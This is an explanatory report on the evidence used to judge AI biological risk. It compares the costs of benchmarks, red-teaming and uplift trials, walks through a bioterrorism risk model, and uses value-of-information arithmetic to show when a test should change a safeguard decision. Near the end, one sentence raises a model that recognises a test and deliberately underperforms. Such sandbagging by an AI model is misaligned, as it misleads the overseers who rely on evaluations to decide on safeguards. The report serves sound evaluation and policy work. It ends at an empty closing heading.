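# How much different kinds of evidence tell us about AI biological risk, for their cost and time

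## The kinds of evidence and what they cost

Developers of large AI models, and the governments that oversee them, have to decide how closely to guard each new model. This is hard in biology because a model that can explain laboratory methods and work out why an experiment failed is useful to students and vaccine researchers, but could also help someone make a biological weapon they could not otherwise make. A developer that takes the danger seriously can strengthen the model's safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and access controls), offer the model only to vetted users, or delay its release. All of these can hinder legitimate work. For example, a filter that stops a would-be attacker will also turn away some biologists with ordinary questions. Evidence about a model's abilities is worth paying for so far as it can improve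 the decision about how closely to guard the model.

Most of the evidence concerns *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the internet alone. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little to what a search engine offers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies improvement, which trials do not always find, since the effect can be zero or negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer for the same reason.

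How much a given uplift matters depends on who receives it. A *threat model* is a specific account of who might cause harm, how, and with what help from AI. One example is a novice (a person with little or no hands-on laboratory experience) who works alone and relies on a chatbot for the skills needed to reconstruct a virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts several kinds of actor. Lone actors gain information and troubleshooting but still lack laboratory skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can act on advice more readily. Insiders can get round verification and monitoring, which weakens any protection built into the AI model. States gain less relative to what they can already do, although even a modest gain could matter a good deal when added to specialist staff and advanced facilities.

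Developers turn these concerns into rules by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares test results for successive models with a threshold labelled "High". A 2024 model scored about 30% on a virology test, showed no significant uplift in a trial, and fell below the threshold. A 2026 model scored about 52%, showed "modest" uplift, and kept its High rating.

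### The main sources of evidence

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored automatically or with a rubric, that testers can rerun on each new model. The best-known example in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built. VCT presents a laboratory problem in virology and asks which of several factors the researcher should change (Cai, 2025, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*). Published counts of its questions differ. *Latest from the FMF*, an update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped pay for the test, gives 322. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 and uses only the 107 that need no images, so two VCT scores may not be based on the same questions. Other benchmarks set tasks instead of questions. In SecureBio's ABC-Bench, an AI agent has to write scripts or protocols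 that carry out a biological task.

In *expert red-teaming*, specialists question a model by hand, often over many turns, to try to draw out dangerous knowledge. A virologist might spend a day testing whether a model knows a practical technique that isn't in any textbook. Paskov and colleagues point out that these sessions often lack the controlled structure needed to estimate cause and effect reliably.

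An *expert forecast* is a probability that researchers collect from specialists or trained forecasters in a structured survey. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when specialists assumed that AI models had gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

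Uplift trials compare how well people perform tasks with and without AI. In a *computer-based uplift trial*, the tasks are written or computational. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved. In a *laboratory uplift trial*, also called a wet-lab trial, people do physical laboratory work. In the largest so far, from the non-profit Active Site, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet only or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Both groups spent eight weeks on five tasks, from basic pipetting to producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that AI made no significant difference to how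 many people completed the core sequence of tasks.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares scoring well on a benchmark to memorising a driver's manual, which does not necessarily predict how well someone drives. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, such as a better written plan, from "real uplift" in the laboratory. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different types of study, and recommends that future evaluations measure planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately.

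### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio's 2026 essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the evidence in four tiers by how much it should convince a sceptic.

Theoretical arguments are the bottom tier of evidence. They draw on the failures of past weapons programmes, interviews with experts and the usefulness of AI in other fields, such as programming. They cost little, and SecureBio says they brought the first researchers and funders into the field. They will not persuade anyone who doubts that a model good at code is also good at biology, or who needs strong evidence for an expensive decision.

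Tier 2 consists of "evals", a broad term for any computer-based measure of a model's ability, from multiple-choice tests to long interrogations by experts. SecureBio compares evals to test-tube studies in drug development, which come between reasoning about mechanisms and full clinical trials. The most valuable result evals can produce is a *rule-out*, which is evidence strong enough to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A rule-out depends on thorough testing, because *under-elicitation*, or testing that fails to bring out a model's full ability, makes the score too low and the model look safer than it is.

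Tier 3 consists of well-run real-world uplift studies. SecureBio considers a weekend trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory hardly better than anecdote, and says the Active Site trial is the only one so far that is large enough. Even a good trial can fail to persuade a decision-maker with a different threat model, such as one who worries about half-trained biologists when the participants were novices.

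Actual incidents and near-misses are at the top. SecureBio doubts that even these would always prove that AI made the difference, because the first attackers may well be people who were almost capable of an attack already. The investigations of the American anthrax letters and of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo took years even without the question of AI's role.

Demonstrations have no tier of their own. A transcript in which a model gives alarming advice can prove that an ability exists, and it gives ministers and journalists a vivid example. It doesn't show how often the model would give such advice, or whether the user would have failed without it. SecureBio therefore treats demonstrations as a way of presenting evidence that has to come from evals and trials.

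Some evidence doesn't fit neatly into the tiers. Computer-based uplift trials have human participants, like the studies in tier 3, but involve no bench work, and a commenter on the essay proposed a sub-tier for roughly this kind of exercise. Forecasts are also hard to place, because SecureBio files forecasting exercises under theoretical arguments, but a forecast can draw on evidence from any tier. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before they knew the results of the Active Site trial, then asked 65 of them the same questions three months later, after they had learned the results. The method was the same both times, but the second set of answers drew on much better information.

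SecureBio is also paid to make benchmarks, and the essay defends them against critics who would accept only laboratory trials. The essay's claim that evals give the best evidence for the money needs checking against actual prices.

### Published prices

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, disclosed its cost in a February 2026 post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Righetti compared it with two benchmarks, VCT and LAB-Bench (a test of practical research skills from the non-profit FutureHouse). Some of the other prices come from grant records, chiefly Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*, *Forecasting Research Institute Red Line Evaluations* and *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call for proposals, *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, gives a general range.

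| What the money pays for | Price | Staff and time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site laboratory trial | $1.9M | Four people for over a year | METR |
| Building VCT | $0.4M (estimate) | Not stated | METR |
| Building LAB-Bench | $2.9M | Two-year grant | METR; Open Philanthropy |
| Measuring how a group of experts performs on VCT | $37,000 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| Online dashboard of model scores on biology tests | $18,550 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
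| Forecasting project on "red lines" for AI in general | $125,000 | Three months | Open Philanthropy |
| One biosecurity project (benchmark, red-teaming or uplift study) | $350,000–600,000 | One year or less | AI Safety Fund |

The laboratory trial cost about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. Hong and colleagues report that participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total, so the trial cost roughly $84 per participant-hour. Besides paying participants by the hour and offering a completion bonus, the organisers needed a laboratory of the right biosafety level, materials, safety training, and assessors who did not know which group a sample came from.

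The two benchmark prices are less certain. Righetti's figure for LAB-Bench matches an Open Philanthropy grant of $2,946,250 for "benchmarks" in the plural. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates the award to March 2024. LAB-Bench came out that year, with much of the two-year grant still to run, so some of the money probably went to later work. The VCT figure of $0.4M is an estimate. The AI Safety Fund supported VCT, and the range in its 2024 call makes that figure plausible, but the call does not give the size of VCT's grant.

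Published prices for forecasts of biological risk are hard to find. The nearest substitute is the $125,000 project in the table, which covered designing the questions as well as forecasting. A survey the size of Parry and colleagues' needs dozens of specialists for a few hours each and no laboratory, so it seems likely to cost a similar order of magnitude.

Expert red-teaming has no clear price either, because funders tend to buy it together with other work. The largest public example is from the European Union. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported a €9.08M tender, in six lots, for help with assessing AI risks. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, put the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at €1.8M. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the winners of that lot will spend three years on threat models, evaluation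 tools, red-teaming and regular briefings. The budget is about €0.6M a year for all of this work, across four classes of weapon.

We know more about how long computer-based trials take than about how much they cost. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, ten participants without a scientific background worked through written tasks over two months, and another 47 typically did one long coding task each. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour. The AI Safety Fund invited proposals for uplift studies capped at $600,000 and one year, which suggests that at least one funder thought a useful study was possible within those limits.

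The cost of running a finished benchmark on a new model matters most for routine monitoring, but it is also the hardest to establish. SecureBio calls it "a fraction" of the building cost, gives no dollar figure, and warns that it may still be significant for models that do a lot of computation before they answer. Running times give some idea. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) ran five current AI agents on 20 tasks for *LabBench*, a start-up's test of experimental decisions (unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench). GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 about 35, for almost identical scores. At those speeds, running the 20 tasks one after another would take roughly two hours to half a day.

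### Why the estimates disagree

Righetti describes the cost of the Active Site trial as comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks. SecureBio sees a "cost cliff" between benchmarks, at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a well-powered uplift study, at millions. The figures conflict less than these descriptions do. VCT's cost falls within SecureBio's range for a benchmark, and the trial cost just under $2M. LAB-Bench is the only exception, and its price may cover several products. Judging by VCT's cost, the trial was about five times as expensive as a good benchmark.

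A much larger gap opens after the first result. Suppose a test costs *F* to build and *m* to run on each model, and gives useful results for *n* models before it goes out of date. The cost per model is then

*F*/*n* + *m*.

With *F* at $0.4M, a benchmark that stays useful for 20 models costs $20,000 per model plus the running cost. The laboratory trial cost $1.9M and gave one result for one generation of models. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies and heard that organisers can't simply rerun a trial when a new model appears, because they would have to recruit new participants.

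Righetti counters that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. This is true of a trial in progress. People in the Active Site trial's AI group could use any model from three companies, and received new ones as the companies released them. But the trial then gives a single result for all the models combined. Separate results for each model would need separate groups, and Hong and colleagues had planned on about 75 people per group. At the average cost per person, 75 more people would cost $0.9M, though the actual increase should be smaller because the laboratory and the tasks already exist. A repeat a year later could reuse the tasks and much of the paperwork, but it would need new participants because the original ones are no longer novices after eight weeks in the laboratory.

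The other disputed quantity is *n*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says benchmarks stay useful for longer than red-teaming or uplift studies, whose results apply to one model and soon become obsolete. Righetti argues that if a benchmark is mainly used to show that models still fall short of experts, it loses that use when a model overtakes them, which has happened within months for most biology benchmarks. A version of VCT that served this purpose for only four models would have cost $100,000 per model. SecureBio replies that benchmarks usually last a few generations of models, and that even those with near-perfect scores can provide some information. On either view, the benchmark is still cheaper per model, by a factor that could be anywhere from under twenty to nearly a hundred.

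Trials also vary widely in size. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, in biology and other fields, ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier biology trials had only 8 to 10. The price of an uplift study means little without the number of participants and the *statistical power*, the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

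The Active Site trial supports SecureBio's higher figure. Its organisers aimed for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Far fewer did in both groups, which left the trial with about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The trial cost $1.9M and was the largest of its kind, but it was still likely to miss a moderate effect. A repeat with adequate power would need more participants, more weeks or easier tasks, and the first two would raise the cost further into the millions.

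### Staff as the limiting factor

In a post for METR, Righetti says the main barrier to running trials is talent, especially people who are good at operations, and not money. Few people have done any of the work involved. The team of four had to design and pilot laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval, recruit 153 people and keep the study going for eight weeks. Future teams will also have to search hundreds of pages of chat logs for wrong advice from a model, and teach novices to get the most out of new models.

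The post is also a recruitment notice for Active Site, which calls for some caution, but other evidence supports it. A funder that had $2.9M for benchmarks in March 2024 could have afforded a laboratory trial, yet no trial of this size began until the summer of 2025. When Paskov and colleagues asked their interviewees to suggest others, they kept hearing names already on their list, and most of the 16 had worked on only one uplift study. SecureBio puts more weight on expense, and the two constraints overlap, since employing four skilled people for a year takes a large share of any budget of this size. Still, if Righetti is right, doubling the money available would not soon double the number of trials. Righetti would prefer that developers pool their contributions to support a few permanent teams, or that government institutes run the trials, and expects a practised team to work faster than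 the first one did.

That gain in speed applies to trials with novices. Righetti expects studies of whether AI helps teams of experts to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Money also becomes a constraint again. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had wanted to study practising lawyers but recruited law students instead because the lawyers' time was too expensive.

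## How to calculate what a test is worth

To work out what a test is worth, a developer needs to estimate how much harm a dangerous model would cause and how often the test would lead to a better decision. These estimates matter as well as the price. Even a cheap benchmark is a waste of money if the developer would do the same thing whatever the score, while a $1.9M laboratory trial is a bargain if it prevents one bad decision about a dangerous model.

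### From a trial result to expected deaths

The first estimate comes from a model that Righetti built at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). The model covers one threat, in which an individual or group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose epidemics because few other biological attacks could kill so many, and individuals and small groups because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to help. The model excludes states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so its result is closer to a minimum for biological risk as a whole.

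The model multiplies six quantities:

people with the means × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic = expected deaths per year.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The table gives the central estimates for a baseline without further AI progress and for a scenario where AI has become much more helpful.

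| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus: baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make a virus: AI scenario | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Not stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Try each year, per million: baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Try each year, per million: AI scenario | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The number of people is one of the best-supported figures. Righetti started from American degree statistics, counted only people of working age who could afford the equipment, and scaled that count up to the whole world. STEM graduates outnumber the PhDs by more than 100 to 1, so even a small rise in their success rate adds many potential attackers.

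Evidence on who could make a virus is much weaker. Righetti used influenza as the benchmark and assumed a working laboratory and no police interference. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even someone with a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. Righetti knew of no public trial of novices doing laboratory work, so relied on an earlier panel of 12 experts, a larger survey, and error rates in other skilled work such as surgery.

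Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. The median survey respondent put a STEM graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Most successes would therefore come from the few who keep going. To make a large difference, AI would have to speed up the many who quit within three to six months.

The "not stopped" row covers everything that could defeat someone who can do the laboratory work: screening by DNA suppliers, trouble setting up a private laboratory, the police, or a failed release. Righetti looked at records of past plots, including a database in which 21 of the 82 individuals who tried to get a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon succeeded. Righetti then adjusted the estimates upwards, because anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably unusually capable.

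The published figures are inconsistent. Righetti's summary tables label the row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the detailed working shows that it gives the share who get through. The figure for STEM graduates also appears as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places. Using 50% for everyone without a PhD would raise the baseline risk by only about a quarter, because people with PhDs account for most of that risk, but it would raise the risk in the AI scenario by about 70%.

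The share of people who would attempt an attack is the hardest quantity to estimate. One method counts known plotters who might have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one. That gives about two STEM graduates in 30 years, or 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. A comparison with plots against American presidents gives about 0.1 per million. Survey answers for PhDs ran as high as 100 per million, but Righetti suspected some respondents had misread the question.

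Righetti uses the same values for all three groups in the last two steps. The chance that a released virus causes an epidemic is about 20%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 40%. This estimate combines the chances that any known design could spread widely (40%), that the attacker picks one that can (50%), and that it takes hold (80%). Righetti bases the death toll on records of natural pandemics and puts it at 2.5 million, with an interval of 0.1 to 10 million. A small chance of an enormous epidemic accounts for much of the average in those records.

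Together these estimates give a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 2,000 expected deaths a year (146 to 35,000).

The AI scenario assumes two test results. In a randomised trial, STEM graduates try to produce an influenza-like virus within three months. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher for those with the best AI models, with refusals removed, than for a comparison group with the internet and AI models from 2023. That group is slightly harder to beat than one with only the internet. In a separate exercise, graduates use AI to help write attack plans, which a panel of security judges scores at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

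If AI models passed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the annual risk would rise to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) and expected deaths to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Righetti values a life at $8.75M, following American government practice, so the 12,000 additional deaths would cost about $100B a year, not counting economic damage. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, the total would reach about 52,000 deaths.

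Only about a third of the increase in risk follows from the trial result itself. Raising the STEM graduates' success rate to 11% and changing nothing else gives an annual risk of roughly 0.5%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's judgements that PhDs would become twice as likely to succeed, that people without STEM degrees would become ten times as likely to succeed, and that people in the two groups without PhDs would be twice as likely to try once they knew AI could help. A developer that got this trial result would still have to decide whether it agreed with those judgements.

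The headline death tolls are also medians from simulations. Decisions based on expected loss should use averages, which are higher than medians when a few outcomes are extremely bad. Multiplying the rise in annual risk by 2.5 million deaths gives about 22,500 additional deaths, or nearly $200B, about twice the headline figure.

### Reviewers' estimates and objections

Righetti paid six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) to make their own estimates, which took about five hours each. Their medians were somewhat lower. They put the annual risk at 0.1% (0.01% to 1%), rising to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) in the AI scenario. They put expected deaths at 2,000 (100 to 68,000), rising to 8,000 (550 to 250,000) in the AI scenario. The specialists alone expected an even smaller change, from 5,000 deaths to 7,000.

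This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning. The respondents to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* had not read it, and their medians were higher. Righetti suggests this is partly because that survey also counted epidemics from laboratory accidents. The reviewers also disagreed more widely than their medians show. For some parameters, one reviewer's 90% interval did not overlap with another's.

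Critics have long questioned whether anyone should quantify the risk of attacks this rare. Public records miss plots that the police foiled or the plotters abandoned. The United States has had about eight known ricin incidents this century, for example, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year have such intentions. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a quiet decade is weak evidence that the next will be quiet. And forecasters can learn little from checking their predictions against the past, because a century without an attack fits an annual risk of 0.1% almost as well as one of 0.01%.

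Another objection is that multiplying a long chain of probabilities tends to give too low an answer if people forget that someone who has passed one step is more likely to pass the next. One reviewer found laboratory and operational success "too intertwined" to estimate separately. Another worried that the process would "compound any errors in estimation".

Righetti replies that developers and governments have to decide anyway, and that explicit assumptions are easier to dispute than hidden ones. This is a good reason to build the model, but it doesn't make the dollar figure reliable. Errors in the death toll or the chance of an epidemic cancel when Righetti compares the risk with and without better AI, because both sides use the same estimates. They don't cancel when a developer compares the harm with the cost of its safeguards, and the value of a test depends on that comparison.

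### When a result has value

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to apply stronger safeguards to a new model before releasing it. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) sets out the general method for a similar choice, whether to launch a new policy or roll it back. The decision-maker works out the loss from each action in each possible state of the world, weights each loss by the probability of that state, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

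Here the model has either crossed a capability threshold or not. The *prior* is the probability, before the test, that it has. A test's *sensitivity* is the chance that it flags a model that has crossed the threshold, and its *false-positive rate* is the chance that it flags one that hasn't. The *posterior* is the probability after the developer has seen the result. With a prior *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the posterior after a clear result (no flag) is

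*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The *value of information* is how much a test result is expected to improve a decision. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) defines it for a medical trial as the expected gain from waiting for the next group of patients' results instead of choosing now, and concludes that recruitment should stop when this gain falls below the cost.

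Let *C* be the cost of the safeguards, and *H* the harm they avert if the model has crossed the threshold. Without a test, the lowest expected loss is the smaller of *C* (apply the safeguards) and *pH* (do without). The formulas are then:

- Value of perfect information = min(*C*, *pH*) − *pC*. A developer that knew the truth would pay for safeguards only when the model was dangerous.
- Value of a real test = min(*C*, *pH*) − the sum, over all possible results, of P(result) × min(*C*, P(crossed | result) × *H*).
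- Net benefit = value of the test − cost of delay − price of the test.

The last formula follows Paoli's *Background on Value of Information Analyses and Overview of Published Framework*, a presentation on chemical safety testing for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Paoli also divides the net benefit by the price of the test to get a return on investment.

Before costs, a test can't have negative value, because the developer can always ignore it. It has positive value only if at least one possible result would change the developer's decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point informally, saying that an AI evaluation's value depends on whether its findings influence deployment decisions and safeguards. Capability thresholds, which Open Philanthropy calls "if-then commitments", are attractive partly because they tie decisions to test results. But they make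 a test valuable only if the developer would not have taken the promised action anyway.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and three invented tests. Safeguards cost the developer and its users $1B a year. If the model has crossed the threshold, they prevent $80B of expected harm (four-fifths of Righetti's headline figure), and otherwise they prevent none. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

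Without safeguards, the expected loss is 5% of $80B, or $4B. Safeguards cost $1B, so a developer with no test should apply them. They are worth their cost whenever the probability is above $1B / $80B, or 1.25%. A test can therefore help only if a clear result would bring the probability below 1.25%, because only then should the developer skip the safeguards. Perfect information would be worth $0.95B, because it would save the developer $1B in the 95% of cases where safeguards aren't needed.

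| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 73% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of danger after a clear result | 0.75% | 1.47% | 0.28% |
| Value at a prior of 1% | $0.41B | $0.53B | $0.70B |
| Value at a prior of 5% | $0.27B | zero | $0.71B |
| Value at a prior of 20% | zero | zero | zero |

Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have crossed the threshold. Test A would flag 45 of these 50 dangerous models and 285 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 670 models it clears, 5 (0.75%) would be dangerous. This is below break-even, so the developer drops the safeguards after a clear result. The developer then pays for safeguards 33% of the time and misses a dangerous model 0.5% of the time, which cost $0.33B and $0.40B on average. The total of $0.73B is $0.27B less than the cost of always applying safeguards.

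Test B clears 916 of the 1,000 models, but 13.5 of those (1.47%) are dangerous. The developer should keep its safeguards whether the test clears or flags a model, so the test doesn't change its decision and is worth nothing. If the developer dropped its safeguards after a clear result, its expected loss would rise from $1B to $1.16B.

This is surprising because Test B classifies 94% of the models correctly, against 71% for Test A. But most of that advantage comes from harmless models, where a mistake costs little. Test C matches Test B on harmless models and misses far fewer dangerous ones, which makes it worth about $0.7B, three-quarters of the value of perfect information.

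A test is worth nothing if every model fails it or every model passes it. Dangerous and harmless models get the same result, so the result doesn't change the developer's estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous.

The prior can matter as much as the test. With a prior of 20%, a clear result from Test C still leaves a 1.30% chance that the model is dangerous, just above break-even, and the other two tests leave much more. So none of the three changes the decision, even though perfect information would be worth $0.8B. With a prior of 1%, the developer would start without safeguards, and a flag from any of the tests would lead it to add them. Test A can change the decision only for priors between about 0.4% and 8%, Test B between 0.09% and 4.3%, and Test C between 0.07% and 19%.

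### Missed dangers and false alarms

Missing a dangerous model costs $79B in the example, which is the $80B of harm less the $1B saved on safeguards. A false alarm costs $1B. When the developer would apply safeguards by default, the value of a test is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C* − *p*(1 − *s*)(*H* − *C*),

or zero if this is negative. The first part is the money saved on harmless models that the test clears, and the second is the damage from dangerous ones that it clears by mistake. At a prior of 5%, an extra percentage point of sensitivity adds about $40M to the value of a test that is already useful, while cutting the false-positive rate by a point adds $9.5M.

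At low priors, lowering the false-positive rate becomes worth more than raising sensitivity. At 1%, a point off the false-positive rate is worth about $10M and a point of sensitivity about $8M, because nearly every model is harmless and the false alarms add up. That is why Test B beats Test A in the 1% row of the table. A developer should want a test with few false alarms if it expects its models to be far below the threshold, and one that misses very little if it thinks the threshold may be close.

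Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 illustrates the asymmetry. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company as calling its stronger safeguards "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. If a missed danger is 79 times as bad as a false alarm, using the safeguards is the right decision whenever the probability that the model needs them is above 1.25%.

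Some decision-makers don't minimise expected loss. Paoli also describes one who sets a target level of risk, regulates a chemical only when 95% sure that its risk is above the target, clears it only when 95% sure that the risk is below, and otherwise waits for more information. In Paoli's example, a quick, cheap test leaves this person unable to decide 69% of the time, and a slower, more precise one 36% of the time. A developer that will relax its safeguards only after a firm rule-out follows a similar rule, but only for clearing a risk. It will value precise tests more, and imprecise tests less, than the formulas here suggest.

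### Value of information in research on AI evaluations

Little published work applies these ideas to AI evaluations, and the closest examples focus more on how much a test reveals than on what it is worth in money.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built an early formal model with value of information as its motivation. They rank tests by the severity of the danger that each can detect, and take the most severe danger found as the estimate for the AI model. If *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of testing at severity *u*, the chance of noticing that a model at level *y* has crossed a threshold *y*\* is

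1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*.

Sensitivity therefore depends on how far the model has gone past the threshold. If testing is equally good at every level, a set of tests that catches 73% of models a certain distance past the threshold would catch about 93% of those twice as far past it. A model that has only just crossed the threshold will usually go unnoticed, so developers learn about the crossing late. However, Bova and colleagues assume that tests never overstate a danger, and they don't model the harm itself, so their model can't be used to weigh false alarms against missed dangers.

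Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, comes closer to a rule for decisions. Kaur measures a result by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the result is if the model is dangerous divided by how probable it is if the model is acceptable. In the worked example, at a 5% prior probability that the model is dangerous, an all-clear result changes the decision only if its ratio is below 0.24. Tests A (0.14) and C (0.053) meet that threshold, but Test B (0.28) does not. At a prior of 20%, the ratio has to be below 0.051, which Test C narrowly misses.

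Kaur applies the ratio to tests that give a model many prompts and count its harmful answers. Suppose that an unacceptable model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. If a model then gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the ratio is about 0.07, which is low enough to change the decision in the example at a prior of 5%. If the rates are ten times lower, the same result has a ratio of 0.77 and would reduce a 5% prior only to 3.9%. For harmful answers rarer than about 1 in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 harmless answers would not halve the odds that the model is unacceptable.

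Adding prompts is often a poor way to improve such a test. Kaur calculates that if a procedure draws out harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one run that finds no harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts on a passive benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1%. If the procedure draws out harm from 90% of both kinds, a run that finds no harm provides no evidence. So when red-teamers report how often their attacks succeed against dangerous models, a developer also needs to know how often the same attacks succeed against acceptable ones.

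These calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms could pass every prompt for the same reason. The clean result would then be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would provide.

### Why the price matters so little here

At a prior of 5%, Test A is worth $270M before costs. Its net benefit would be $268M if it cost as much as the Active Site trial, and about $260M if it cost five times as much. Test B would not be worth buying at any price. Test C is worth about $435M more than Test A, which would justify a far more expensive test than anyone has yet run. Similarly, in Paoli's example, one test costs 1,000 times as much as the other, but price hardly affects the net benefit of either. However, the wait for the slower test makes its value negative for a decision-maker who minimises total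 cost.

In this example, a test's error rates and the developer's prior matter far more than its price, mainly because the harm is so large. The next table keeps the 5% prior and the $1B cost of safeguards, and assumes that safeguards avert four-fifths of the harm under each of several readings of Righetti's results.

| Source of the harm estimate | Harm averted | Break-even | Test A | Test B | Test C |
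|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist reviewers' medians | $14B | 7.1% | $0.30B | $0.43B | $0.57B |
| All reviewers' medians | $42B | 2.4% | $0.46B | $0.35B | $0.80B |
| Righetti's headline figure | $80B | 1.25% | $0.27B | zero | $0.71B |
| Righetti's central estimates, multiplied | $157B | 0.63% | zero | zero | $0.51B |

Test B's value rises from zero to $0.35B if the developer believes the reviewers instead of Righetti, and Test A becomes worthless if the developer uses averages instead of medians. Both changes are well within Righetti's intervals. Only Test C is valuable in every row, so a developer that can't determine how large the harm would be has a good reason to pay for a test with low rates of both kinds of error.

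The example also assumes that one developer's safeguards avert most of the harm. If attackers could get the same help from another company's model, or from one that anyone can download, the safeguards would avert much less and the break-even probability would rise. The example also simplifies by treating safeguards as all or nothing. A cheaper partial measure, such as restricting a few topics, would have its own break-even point, so a test that couldn't justify removing all the safeguards might still justify lighter ones. Finally, the calculation covers a single decision, but a benchmark can inform decisions about many models.

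The error rates are the least certain inputs. Developers can't measure them without a set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless. For an uplift trial, statistical power provides a starting point, because it is the trial's sensitivity to a given effect. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the odds of success and the false-positive rate is the conventional 5%. The Active Site trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling, so a null result would reduce a 5% prior only to 3.4%, and the developer in the example would keep its safeguards. A null result from a trial with 90% power would reduce the prior to about 0.55%, low enough to drop the safeguards.

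## Benchmarks and what their scores can show

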